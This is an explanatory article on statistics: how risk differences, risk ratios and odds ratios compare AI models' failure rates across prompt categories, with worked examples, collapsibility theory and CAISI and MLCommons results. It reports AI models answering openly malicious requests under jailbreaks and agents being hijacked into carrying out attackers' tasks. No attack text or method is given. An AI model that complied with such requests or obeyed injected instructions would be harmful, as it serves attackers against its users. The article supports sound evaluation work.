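# Risk ratio, odds ratio or risk difference: comparing AI models' failure rates across prompt categories

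## Failure rates and three ways to compare them

In many safety evaluations of AI models, evaluators send the model a set of test prompts, and a grader (a person or a program) decides whether each response is a failure. The share of responses that are failures is the model's failure rate, which statisticians also call its risk. Depending on the test, a failure might be answering a request the model should have refused, or following malicious instructions while working on a user's task. A single model's rate is hard to interpret alone, so evaluators usually compare a new model with a baseline model, such as its predecessor or a competitor's product.

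Subtracting the baseline model's failure rate from the new model's gives the risk difference, and dividing the new model's rate by the baseline's gives the risk ratio. Dividing their odds of failure in the same order gives the odds ratio. All three measures are standard in medicine, where researchers have argued since at least the 1950s about which one to report. The same argument applies to AI evaluation because the measures make the same results look different, and because each needs different arithmetic to combine results across kinds of prompt.

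### Two models, one set of prompts

In the simplest case, both models answer the same prompts and every response gets a yes-or-no grade. The prompts fall into categories, such as types of hazard, and the evaluators report failure rates for each category and for the whole set. The prompt mix is the share of the set that each category makes up.

Testing both models on the same prompts prevents confounding by prompt mix, a common source of error. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones. Evaluators test the new model on a set with three hard prompts for every easy one, and the baseline on a set with the opposite mix. The new model's overall failure rate is 40% and the baseline's is 20%. The new model appears to fail twice as often, but only because a larger share of its prompts were hard. When both models answer the same prompts, each category has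 the same weight in both overall rates, so models with equal rates in every category also have equal overall rates.

Medical researchers seldom have it this easy. A patient either receives a treatment or does not, and nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person, as Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, point out in their review of the measures. A randomised trial gets around this by making the two groups of patients alike on average. An evaluator can give the very same prompt to both models. (Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a prompt can fail on one run and pass on the next. Even a single prompt therefore has a failure rate.)

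Models tested on the same prompt categories sometimes receive differently worded prompts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how often an attacker can hijack an AI agent, meaning get it to carry out the attacker's task while it works for a user. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model, every model faced the same four attacker tasks through the same three delivery channels. But for each model, task and channel, CAISI used a separate set of trial scenarios to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks. This is a sensible way to imitate an attacker who tries several things, though the exact wording varies between models because each faces the attack that worked best on it in the trials.

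A yes-or-no grade also requires a decision about what counts as a failure. In the same assessment's test of malicious cyber requests, CAISI counted the responses that its graders scored as "fully compliant" and separately measured how much relevant detail the responses contained. A stricter or looser threshold would change both models' failure rates and every measure of the gap between them.

### The formulas

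Let p₁ be the new model's failure rate and p₀ the baseline's. The odds of failure are the failure rate divided by one minus the failure rate. A rate of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11, a rate of 50% gives odds of 1, and a rate of 90% gives odds of 9. Odds are close to the rate when failures are rare, and they grow without limit as the rate approaches 100%.

| Measure | Formula | Value if the models fail equally often |
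|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | 0 |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 1 |
| Safe-response ratio | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 1 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 1 |

Each difference is the new model's value minus the baseline's, and each ratio is the new model's value divided by the baseline's. A risk difference above 0, or a risk ratio or odds ratio above 1, means the new model fails more often than the baseline. The safe-response ratio is the risk ratio calculated with non-failures instead of failures, so a value above 1 means the new model fails less often. Medical statisticians call it the survival ratio.

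The risk ratio and the safe-response ratio measure different things, and neither determines the other. If failures go from 1% to 2%, the risk ratio is 2 and the safe-response ratio is 0.99, so the new model fails twice as often but gives only about 1% fewer safe responses. In 1958 the statistician Mindel Sheps, whom Colnet and colleagues quote, wrote that researchers must decide "whether we shall count the failures or the successes". This decision matters much less for the risk difference and the odds ratio, because counting safe responses instead of failures only changes the sign of the former and turns the latter into its reciprocal. This symmetry is one of the odds ratio's main advantages.

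The odds ratio equals the risk ratio divided by the safe-response ratio. When failures are rare in both models, the safe-response ratio is close to 1, so the odds ratio nearly equals the risk ratio. When failures are common, the two differ more. Colnet and colleagues show this with data on blood pressure treatment and stroke. Treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a low baseline risk (15 strokes per 1,000 people) and in patients with a higher one (200 per 1,000). The odds ratio was 0.60 in the low-risk group and 0.55 in the higher-risk group.

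Only the risk difference can always be calculated. The risk ratio and the odds ratio are both undefined when the baseline never fails, because they would require division by zero. The odds ratio is also undefined when the new model fails every time.

Each measure can be category-specific or overall. A category-specific (or conditional) measure compares the two models within one category, or on one prompt. An overall (or marginal) measure compares their failure rates over all the prompts. It is calculated from the two overall rates, not by averaging the category values, although for some measures a suitable average gives the same answer. In an early post on its hijacking tests, CAISI advised evaluators to look at task-specific results as well as the aggregate.

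### An example with two categories

In a hypothetical test with 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, the baseline model fails on 10 of the easy prompts and 50 of the hard ones. The new model fails on 50 of the easy prompts and 90 of the hard ones. Over all 200 prompts, the baseline has 60 failures and the new model has 140.

| | Easy category | Hard category | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model's failure rate | 10% | 50% | 30% |
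| New model's failure rate | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Risk difference | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| Risk ratio | 5 | 1.8 | 2.33 |
| Safe-response ratio | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 9 | 5.44 |

An evaluator could draw three different conclusions from this table about where the new model got worse. The decline is larger in the easy category by the risk ratio, because failures there are five times as common as before. It is larger in the hard category by the safe-response ratio, because only a fifth of the safe responses there remain. It is the same in both categories by the risk difference and by the odds ratio. All four measures are calculated correctly from the same 400 responses.

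The odds ratio is 9 in both the easy and hard categories but 5.44 overall. The risk difference is the same overall as in each category, and the overall risk ratio of 2.33 falls between the category values of 1.8 and 5, as one would expect of a summary. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible, and the discrepancy comes from the curved relation between failure rates and odds. Confounding by prompt mix can't explain it, since both models answered the same prompts. Neither can a small sample, since the same failure rates on a million prompts would also give 5.44.

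AI evaluation already uses odds. CAISI charts models' overall capability on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. A rise from 10% to 50% and a rise from 50% to 90% each have an odds ratio of 9, so both are steps of about 382 points on this scale, and they are equal just as they are in the bottom row of the table.

### How far the measures diverge on a real result

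On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. One part tested whether the models would respond to openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, while the US reference models responded to 8%.

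If responding rather than refusing counts as a failure, R1-0528 failed 94% of the time and the US models together failed 8% of the time. With the US models as the baseline, the risk difference is 86 percentage points and the risk ratio is 94 divided by 8, or about 12. The odds of failure are 94 to 6 for R1-0528 and 8 to 92 for the US models, which gives an odds ratio of about 180. For refusals, the risk ratio is about 15, since the US models refused 92% of the time and R1-0528 refused 6% of the time. The odds ratio is so large because it is the product of the two risk ratios, 11.75 and 15.33. It does not mean that R1-0528 was 180 times as likely to fail, since even 13 times the baseline rate of 8% would exceed 100%.

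Press accounts of the evaluation give further failure rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that on one agent-hijacking task, the older DeepSeek R1 failed in 37% of tests and US models in 4%. *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review) reports that on another task, DeepSeek V3.1 failed in 48% of attempts and the leading US model in none. These figures are second-hand and concern different DeepSeek models, but they help show how the measures behave.

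| Test and DeepSeek model | Failure rates | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Safe-response ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, R1-0528 | 94% against 8% | 86 points | 11.8 | 0.07 | 180 |
| One hijacking task, R1 | 37% against 4% | 33 points | 9.3 | 0.66 | 14 |
| Another hijacking task, V3.1 | 48% against 0% | 48 points | no value | 0.52 | no value |

The first two results have similar risk ratios, but their odds ratios differ by a factor of nearly 13 because R1-0528 almost never refused under the jailbreak, while R1 still resisted most of the hijacking attempts. The third result has no risk ratio or odds ratio, but its gap of 48 points is still worth reporting.

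Ratios are also sensitive to small changes near the ends of the scale. Ticong reports the jailbreak results as ranges, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models. Between the smallest gap these ranges allow (95% against 12%) and the largest (100% against 5%), the risk difference rises from 83 to 95 points and the risk ratio from about 8 to 20. The odds ratio starts at about 139 and has no upper limit, because the odds of failure are infinite at 100%.

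The most widely repeated figure came from the hijacking tests. NIST also announced that agents running on R1-0528 were "on average, 12 times more likely" than those running on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated it. This figure is close to the jailbreak's risk ratio only by coincidence. Taken literally, "12 times more likely" could mean a risk ratio of 13, the baseline plus 12 times the baseline, but most people who use the phrase mean 12 times as likely.

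NIST's announcement omits the failure rates behind this average and the method CAISI used to calculate it. Evaluators could average each side's failure rates over the tasks and then divide, or they could calculate a risk ratio for each task and average those. In the two-category example, the first method gives 2.33 and the second gives 3.4. The second method fails if the baseline's failure rate is zero on any task, so CAISI is somewhat more likely to have used the first, though this is a guess. Without the rates, a risk ratio of 12 could mean failure rates of 12% and 1%, a gap of 11 points, or 96% and 8%, a gap of 88 points.

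The choice of scale matters because it affects how people react to a result. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies from 1992 in which doctors' willingness to prescribe a treatment depended on how the researchers expressed its effect. They also cite later work that found newspapers mostly report medical effects in relative terms, which makes the effects sound more dramatic. Readers of AI evaluations are probably influenced by the scale too.

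The DeepSeek results are for 2025 models and are weak evidence about the models developers offer now. CAISI has since evaluated a successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, found that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against that model, though attacks that an automated system developed during testing were more successful. If GLM-5.2 were the baseline for the public attacks, every other model's risk ratio and odds ratio would be undefined, because calculating them would require dividing by zero. Each model's risk difference would equal its own failure rate.

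## How category results combine into an overall risk difference or risk ratio

The overall risk ratio and the overall risk difference are both weighted averages of their category values, so each falls between the lowest and highest of those values. For example, if the risk ratio is 5 on easy prompts and 1.8 on hard ones, the overall ratio is between 1.8 and 5. This holds for the risk ratio as long as the baseline model fails at least once in every category, and for the risk difference without that condition. The two measures need different weights, and averaging with the wrong ones gives the wrong overall figure.

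### The weights

Let wₖ be the share of the prompts that fall in category k, p₁ₖ the new model's failure rate in that category and p₀ₖ the baseline's. To get a model's overall failure rate, multiply each category rate by the category's share and add up the results:

p₁ = Σ wₖ p₁ₖ and p₀ = Σ wₖ p₀ₖ

The shares are the same in both sums because both models answered the same prompts. Subtracting one sum from the other gives the overall risk difference:

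p₁ − p₀ = Σ wₖ (p₁ₖ − p₀ₖ)

The overall risk difference is the average of the category differences, weighted by each category's share of the prompts. If a quarter of the prompts concern weapons, the weapons category gets a quarter of the weight, regardless of how either model did on it.

For the risk ratio, divide the new model's sum by p₀, then multiply and divide each term by p₀ₖ:

p₁ / p₀ = Σ (wₖ p₀ₖ / p₀) × (p₁ₖ / p₀ₖ)

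The first factor in each term is the category's weight, and the second is its risk ratio. The weight is the share of the baseline's failures that fall in that category, so the weights add up to 1. In the two-category example, the baseline failed on 10 easy prompts and 50 hard ones, so the weights are 1/6 and 5/6. The overall risk ratio is 5 × 1/6 + 1.8 × 5/6, or 2.33. The plain average of 5 and 1.8 is 3.4, which is too high because it gives the easy category half the weight when that category has only a sixth of the baseline's failures.

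The safe-response ratio works the same way with safe responses in place of failures, so category k has weight wₖ (1 − p₀ₖ) / (1 − p₀). The baseline gave 140 safe responses, 90 of them to easy prompts, so the weights are 9/14 and 5/14.

| Measure | Easy value | Easy weight | Hard value | Hard weight | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 40 points | 1/2 | 40 points | 1/2 | 40 points |
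| Risk ratio | 5 | 1/6 | 1.8 | 5/6 | 2.33 |
| Safe-response ratio | 0.56 | 9/14 | 0.20 | 5/14 | 0.43 |

The risk ratio therefore depends mostly on the categories where the baseline fails most, and the safe-response ratio on those where it fails least.

These formulas come from epidemiology. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2017) give short proofs for the risk difference and the risk ratio in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, and state the matching weights for the safe-response ratio. They trace the risk ratio's weights to a 1972 paper by the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen, who stated them without proof. They also point out that the weights depend on the ratio's direction, so someone who divides the baseline's failure rate by the new model's has to use the new model's failures as weights. In medicine the right weights can be hard to find, but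 an evaluator who has run both models on the same prompts only has to count the baseline's failures in each category.

The weights can be very uneven on real benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report results for eight open-weight models on 24 prompts from each of eleven hazard categories. Without a jailbreak, the models together failed on 1.56% of the violent crime prompts and 20.31% of the sexual content prompts. For a baseline model with the average failure rate in each category, sexual content would have 17% of the weight in the overall risk ratio and violent crime 1.3%, though each makes up an eleventh of the prompts.

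If a new model matched that baseline everywhere except on violent crime, where it failed twice as often, its overall risk ratio would be 1.013. If it failed twice as often on sexual content instead, the ratio would be 1.17. The overall risk difference for the violent crime change would also be small, because doubling a rate of 1.56% in one of eleven categories adds only 0.14 percentage points to the overall rate. When a model gets much worse in a category where failures are rare, neither overall figure changes much, so evaluators have to check the category results.

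The formula also shows that calculating an overall risk ratio requires the baseline's failure rate in each category, as well as the category ratios and the prompt mix. NIST's announcement omitted these baseline rates when it gave its average of 12 for agent hijacking.

### What "collapsible" means

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its category values combine into the overall value in this way, but some definitions are stricter than others. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, start with a strict one, in which the measure must have the same value in every category and overall. In their example, the risks are 80% and 60% in one half of a population and 40% and 20% in the other. The risk difference meets this definition because it is 20 points in each half and overall. The risk ratio does not, because it is 1.33 in one half and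 2 in the other, although the overall ratio of 1.5 is a weighted average of the two. To allow for such cases, they also call a summary of the category values collapsible if it equals the overall value.

Strict collapsibility describes one set of results. When choosing a measure, it is more useful to know whether suitable weights exist for every possible set of results, which is how Huitfeldt and colleagues propose defining collapsibility. Their definition separates the arithmetic of the measure from faults in the data such as confounding, which can make even the risk difference look non-collapsible. Only the arithmetic matters when both models answer the same prompts.

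Colnet and colleagues call a measure collapsible if the weights are positive, add up to 1, and depend only on the category shares and the baseline's results. They call it directly collapsible if the weights are just the category shares. The risk difference is directly collapsible. The risk ratio and the safe-response ratio are collapsible, but not directly, because their weights also depend on the baseline's failure rates.

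The weights must not depend on the new model's results. Otherwise, an evaluator could look at the results and choose weights that produce any overall value between the lowest and highest category values.

Colnet and colleagues, using a term from Liu and colleagues (2022), call a measure logic-respecting if its overall value always lies within the range of its category values. Every collapsible measure is logic-respecting, because an average with positive weights can't fall outside the range of the values being averaged. So a collapsible measure that has the same value in every category also has that value overall, whatever the prompt mix. The odds ratio is neither collapsible nor logic-respecting. It can be 9 in both categories and 5.44 overall, even though any weighted average of 9 and 9 is 9.

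### The number needed to treat

A measure can be logic-respecting without being collapsible. The usual example is the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the risk difference. In medicine, it is the average number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad outcome. For AI models, it would be the average number of prompts per extra failure when the new model replaces the baseline, so a risk difference of 40 percentage points means one extra failure for every 2.5 prompts.

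In the blood pressure data that Colnet and colleagues use, doctors would have to treat 167 low-risk patients to prevent one stroke, but only 13 higher-risk patients. The overall number is 22, which is between the two but far below 95, their average weighted by group size (53% of the patients were low-risk).

Different weights would give 22, but those weights can't be set in advance. We can compare two possible new models with the baseline from the two-category example, which fails on 10% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones.

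| | Easy category | Hard category | Overall | Easy weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new model's failure rate | 20% | 90% | 55% | |
| Prompts per extra failure | 10 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Second new model's failure rate | 50% | 60% | 55% | |
| Prompts per extra failure | 2.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.8 |

The baseline and the prompt mix are the same in both comparisons, but the easy category needs a weight of 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Since the weights depend on the new model, the measure isn't collapsible.

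The number needed to treat is the reciprocal of the risk difference. When all the category differences are positive, its overall value stays within the range of the category values, because the overall risk difference lies between the category differences and taking reciprocals of positive numbers only reverses their order. This argument fails if the new model is worse in one category and better in another. For example, if two equal categories have differences of +10 and −5 points, their numbers needed to treat are 10 and −20. The overall difference is +2.5 points, which gives 40, outside that range. Colnet and colleagues class the number needed to treat as logic-respecting, but that is true only when all the category differences have the same sign. New models often improve in some categories and get worse in others, so evaluators are better off using the risk difference itself.

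### A changing reference in AILuminate's grades

Even a collapsible measure gives odd results if the baseline changes between the category comparisons and the overall one. This can happen in AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots, which covers 12 hazard categories. To grade a system, version 1.0 divides its rate of violating responses by a reference rate, which gives a risk ratio with the reference as the baseline (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). A ratio of 0.5 or less earns Very Good, above 0.5 and below 1.5 earns Good, from 1.5 to below 3 earns Fair, and 3 or more earns Poor. The top grade, Excellent, instead requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%.

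MLCommons derives the reference rate from the two best-performing "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It uses the higher of their two violation rates, choosing it separately for each hazard and for the overall grade. The aim is to ensure that at least two accessible systems earn Good or better.

Suppose that there are only two hazards, with equal numbers of prompts, and that the two reference systems have opposite weaknesses.

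| | Hazard A | Hazard B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reference system | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Second reference system | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Reference rate (the worse of the two) | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Tested system | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Ratio | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Grade | Good | Good | Fair |

The tested system has a lower violation rate than the reference on both hazards, but 1.5 times the reference's rate overall. This happens because the reference changes between the grades, not because of the risk ratio. The hazard grades compare the tested system with an imaginary system that combines the first reference system's high violation rate on hazard A with the second's high rate on hazard B. The overall grade compares it with a real system that has only one of these weaknesses. Against the first reference system alone, the ratios would be 0.9 on hazard A, 4.5 on hazard B and 1.5 overall, so the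 overall ratio would fall between the two hazard ratios.

(A ratio of exactly 1.5 is on the boundary between grades. Ghosh and colleagues count it as Fair, while the benchmark page of MLCommons reserves Fair for "more than 1.5x". If the tested system's rate were 9.5%, the ratios would be 0.95 and 1.58, and the grades would be Good and Fair under either wording.)

The overall ratio is at least the weighted average of the hazard ratios and at most twice that average. Choosing the worse system separately for each hazard can only add violations, so the average of the hazard references is at least as high as the overall reference. It is at most twice as high, because the worse rate on each hazard is no more than the sum of the two systems' rates. A system that earns Good on every hazard could therefore drop to Fair overall, but not to Poor. The effect is probably small in practice if the two reference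 systems have similar strengths and weaknesses.

MLCommons could remove the inconsistency by using the average of the hazard references, 10% here, as the overall reference. The tested system's overall ratio would then be 0.9, and both reference systems would still earn Good. MLCommons could also use a single reference system throughout, as it has done in its newer jailbreak benchmarks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) uses one reference system for text prompts and another for prompts that include images, and keeps the same grade bands. Maple and colleagues also keep the bands and use one fixed system, the accessible model that came second on prompts without a jailbreak.

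The safety benchmark still seems to use the original rule. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, still describes the overall grade and the grade for each hazard as based on two accessible systems "composited" into a reference model. The overall grade may therefore not be a summary of the hazard grades.

### Categories where the baseline never fails

A category's risk ratio is undefined if the baseline model has no failures in it, which is common when categories are small and failures are rare. In the results from Maple and colleagues, the failure rate of 1.56% on violent crime works out to three failures in 192 responses from eight models. At least five of the models therefore had no failures in that category, so they could not serve as the baseline for its risk ratio.

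The overall risk ratio may still exist, but it is no longer an average of the category ratios. Suppose the baseline fails on none of 100 prompts in one category and 20 of 100 in another, while the new model fails on 10 and 20. The only category ratio that exists is 1, in the second category. The overall ratio is 30 failures divided by 20, or 1.5. By the formula, the first category should have no weight, since it contains none of the baseline's failures, yet the new model's 10 failures there account for the whole increase. Colnet and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every baseline rate is strictly between 0 and 1. (The upper limit is for the safe-response ratio, which is undefined where the baseline always fails.)

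An evaluator who averages only the defined ratios would report 1 in this example and miss the new failures. It is safer to calculate the overall ratio from the two overall failure rates and to report the first category as a risk difference of 10 points. Leaving out a category in which neither model ever fails does not change the overall risk ratio, because both overall rates rise by the same factor. But it inflates the overall risk difference, which would double if the omitted category held half the prompts.

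Zeros are also a problem for grades based on ratios. If the reference never fails on a hazard, a system that fails on 1% of the prompts fails too often to be graded Excellent, and the ratio needed to assign any other grade is undefined. AILuminate's original rule makes this less likely than using a single reference system would, because the reference rate for a hazard is zero only if both accessible systems have a perfect record on it.

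## Why the overall odds ratio can differ from every category's odds ratio

Averaging over categories changes the odds ratio because, for a fixed odds ratio, the new model's failure rate is a curved function of the baseline's. For a fixed risk difference or risk ratio, the function is a straight line, so averaging doesn't change those measures. In the two-category example, the new model's odds of failure are 9 times the baseline's in each category but 5.44 times overall. When the odds ratio is the same in every category, the overall odds ratio is closer to 1, unless the two models fail equally often or the baseline's failure rate is the same in every category.

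### The curve

Suppose the odds ratio in a category is t and the baseline model's failure rate there is p. The baseline's odds of failure are p / (1 − p), so the new model's odds are tp / (1 − p). Dividing these odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a failure rate:

f(p) = tp / (1 − p + tp)

For an odds ratio of 9, the formula gives these values:

| Baseline model's failure rate | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
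|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model's failure rate | 0% | 50% | 79% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

The first 10 percentage points of the baseline's failure rate add 50 points to the new model's rate, while the last 50 add only 10. A curve that flattens like this is called concave, and a straight line drawn between any two points on it runs below the curve.

The easy category is the point (10%, 50%) on this curve, and the hard category is the point (50%, 90%). Each has half the prompts, so the overall point (30%, 70%) is halfway along the straight line between them. Where the first rate is 30%, the curve is at 79%, above the line. For an overall odds ratio of 9, the new model would have to fail on about 159 of the 200 prompts, but it fails on 140.

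The same argument works for any number of categories and any prompt mix. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average. So the new model's overall failure rate is at most f(p₀), where p₀ is the baseline's overall rate, and the overall odds ratio is at most t. If t is below 1, the curve is convex and lies below the straight line. The new model's overall rate is then at least f(p₀), which again puts the odds ratio closer to 1. Swapping the two models in the example would give an odds ratio of 0.11 in each category and 0.18 overall.

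Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2021), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain the effect this way and give a more extreme example, in which the baseline risk varies from almost 0% to almost 100% across a population and the odds ratio is 10 for everyone. The overall odds ratio is about 1.6. A risk ratio of 5 makes no sense for a category where the baseline fails half the time, because it implies a failure rate of 250%. An odds ratio of 5 always gives a possible rate, but they point out that any measure that keeps rates between 0% and 100% must relate the baseline rate to the new rate by a curve rather than a straight line.

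In *Rothman diagrams*, Kenah (2025) turns this into a general test. He plots the risk without exposure on the horizontal axis and the risk with exposure on the vertical axis, then draws contour lines through the points where a measure has the same value. When a measure's contour lines are straight, as they are for the risk difference and the risk ratio, a value shared by every category must also be the overall value. The odds ratio's contour lines are curved, except for the diagonal where the two risks are equal.

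The new model's odds of failure are 9 times the baseline's in every category, but the overall odds ratio is lower because it is calculated from the overall failure rates, not from the average of the category odds. The new model's category odds are 1 and 9, which average 5. The baseline's are 1/9 and 1, which average 0.56, so the ratio of the averages is still 9. The odds calculated from the overall failure rates are 2.33 for the new model and 0.43 for the baseline, a ratio of about 5.4. One of Cummings's main objections to the odds ratio, in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios* (2009), is that when baseline risks vary, the overall odds ratio is neither the change in the average odds nor the average of the individual odds ratios.

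### When the category odds ratios differ

The overall odds ratio can fall outside the range of the categories' odds ratios even when those differ, as they usually do in real data. If the new model in the example failed on 40% of the easy prompts instead of 50%, the odds ratio would be 6 in the easy category and 9 in the hard one. The overall failure rates would be 30% and 65%, which give an odds ratio of 4.33.

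When both models answer the same prompts and the new model fails at least as often as the baseline in every category, the overall odds ratio can be lower than every category's odds ratio, but it can't exceed the highest or fall below 1. To see why, let T be the highest category odds ratio. In each category, the new model's failure rate is at most the rate that an odds ratio of T would give. By Jensen's inequality, the average of those hypothetical rates is at most the rate T would give at the baseline's overall failure rate, so the overall odds ratio is at most T. It is also at least 1, because a model that fails at least as often in every category also fails at least as often overall.

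If the new model is at least as good as the old one in every category, the overall odds ratio is no lower than the lowest category value and no higher than 1. If the new model is worse in some categories and better in others, the overall odds ratio stays between the lowest and highest category values. In every case, it lies within the smallest range that includes 1 and all the category values.

These limits let a reader draw conclusions about the categories from the overall odds ratio alone. In CAISI's jailbreak test, the overall odds ratio between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and the US models was about 180. If all the models answered the same requests, at least one category must have had an odds ratio at least that high, however CAISI divided the requests.

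Wermuth (1987), in *Parametric Collapsibility and the Lack of Moderating Effects in Contingency Tables*, reaches the result about direction by another route. When both treatments have the same mix of patients, the overall risk ratio can't reverse a direction that all the category risk ratios share. The odds ratio is always on the same side of 1 as the risk ratio, so it can't reverse either. (If the two models answer different mixes of prompts, reversals are possible.)

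Good and Mittal (1987), in *The Amalgamation and Geometry of Two-by-Two Contingency Tables*, use the term "amalgamation paradox" for cases where the value for a combined table is outside the interval between the values for its parts. Cummings gives an example for odds ratios, a hypothetical trial in which everyone has either a 20% or an 80% risk without treatment, and the treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 4. Most of the men are high-risk and most of the women are low-risk. The odds ratio is 2.65 for men and 2.91 for women, but 2.58 for everyone together.

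Averaging pulls the odds ratio toward 1 twice in this trial. The odds ratio falls from 4 to 2.65 and 2.91 within the two sexes, because each sex includes people at both levels of risk, and then to 2.58 when the sexes are combined. Likewise, if the prompts in a category vary in difficulty, averaging has already pulled that category's odds ratio toward 1.

Even when the overall odds ratio falls between the categories' odds ratios, it is usually closer to 1 than a weighted average of them, though this is harder to notice. *Defining, Quantifying, and Interpreting “Noncollapsibility” in Epidemiologic Studies of Measures of “Effect”* (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2020) includes an example where the odds ratios are 26.3 and 2.6 in two groups and 5.5 overall. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, a standard weighted average of the group values, is 6.4.

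### Published examples

Two of the best-known small tables demonstrating the effect are from Miettinen and Cook (1981) and Newman (2004), and Whitcomb and Naimi reproduce both. In each row below, the two treatment groups have the same mix of low-risk and high-risk people. The arrows go from the risk without treatment or exposure to the risk with it.

| Example | Low-risk group | High-risk group | Share in high-risk group | Odds ratio in each group | Overall odds ratio |
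|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland and colleagues | 20% → 40% | 60% → 80% | 50% | 2.67 | 2.25 |
| Huitfeldt and colleagues | 25% → 50% | 50% → 75% | 25% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Newman | 10% → 40% | 60% → 90% | 33% | 6 | 3.6 |
| Colnet and colleagues | 0.6% → 3.5% | 20% → 60% | 9% | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Miettinen and Cook | 1% → 5% | 95% → 99% | 50% | 5.21 | 1.17 |

Colnet and colleagues adapted their example from a 1987 paper by Greenland. They report odds ratios of 0.167, 0.166 and 0.26 for not having the outcome, and the table shows the reciprocals. Huitfeldt and colleagues use their own example to prove that the odds ratio isn't collapsible.

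The Miettinen and Cook example is extreme because one group almost never has the outcome and the other almost always does. In the low-risk group the outcome becomes five times as common, and in the high-risk group four-fifths of the people who would have avoided it now have it. Yet the overall risk rises only from 48% to 52%, which looks like a very small effect.

Whitcomb and Naimi thought such examples showed little about how large the gap usually is, so they calculated it for a range of milder cases. In one set, a quarter of the population has a risk factor that multiplies the odds of disease by the same number as the exposure under study. When that number is 1.5, the overall odds ratio is still 1.50 to two decimal places. When it is 3 and the baseline odds are 0.11, the overall odds ratio is 2.85. When it is 10, the overall odds ratio is 6.38. They conclude that the effect is common but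 often small.

### What makes the gap large

With equal category odds ratios, the gap is zero if the common value is 1, because the curve is then a straight line. It is also zero if the baseline's failure rate is the same in every category, because there is then only one point on the curve and nothing to average. Wermuth proves for two categories that there are no other exceptions when both treatments have the same mix. (If the baseline rates are equal but the odds ratios are not, the overall value stays within their range.)

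Otherwise, the gap grows with the strength of the effect and the spread of the baseline rates. The table shows the overall odds ratio for two equal categories with an average baseline failure rate of 30%.

| Baseline failure rates | Overall value if each category's odds ratio is 2 | Overall value if each category's odds ratio is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 2 | 9 |
| 25% and 35% | 1.98 | 8.75 |
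| 10% and 50% | 1.72 | 5.44 |
| 1% and 59% | 1.44 | 2.39 |

*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) includes a similar calculation, in which the odds ratio is 2.72 in each of two equally sized groups. With baseline risks of 18% and 62%, the overall odds ratio is about 2.2, and it gets closer to 1 as the baseline risks move further apart.

Failure rates on safety benchmarks can vary enough across categories to make the overall odds ratio noticeably different from the category odds ratios. Suppose a baseline model has the MLCommons failure rates of 1.56% on violent crime and 20.31% on sexual content, with equal numbers of prompts in each category. If a new model had an odds ratio of 2 against it in both categories, the overall odds ratio would be 1.84. With an odds ratio of 9 in both, it would be 5.7. So the difference is probably minor when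 evaluators compare similar models, and large when they compare a well-defended model with a poorly defended one.

The prompt mix also affects the gap. In the two-category example, the overall odds ratio is 5.44 when half the prompts are hard, 6 when a quarter are hard, and 9 when none are. The risk difference is 40 points for all three mixes. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) similarly warns medical modellers that the overall odds ratio depends on the mix of patients, even if a treatment's odds ratio and risk difference are each constant across patients.

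Kenah uses data on smoking and death over 20 years among women in Newcastle to show how much the mix can matter. About 15% of the women under 65 died, compared with 86% of the older women. A model with one odds ratio for both age groups estimates it at 1.54. In a population with about equal numbers of younger and older women, the overall odds ratio would be only 1.23.

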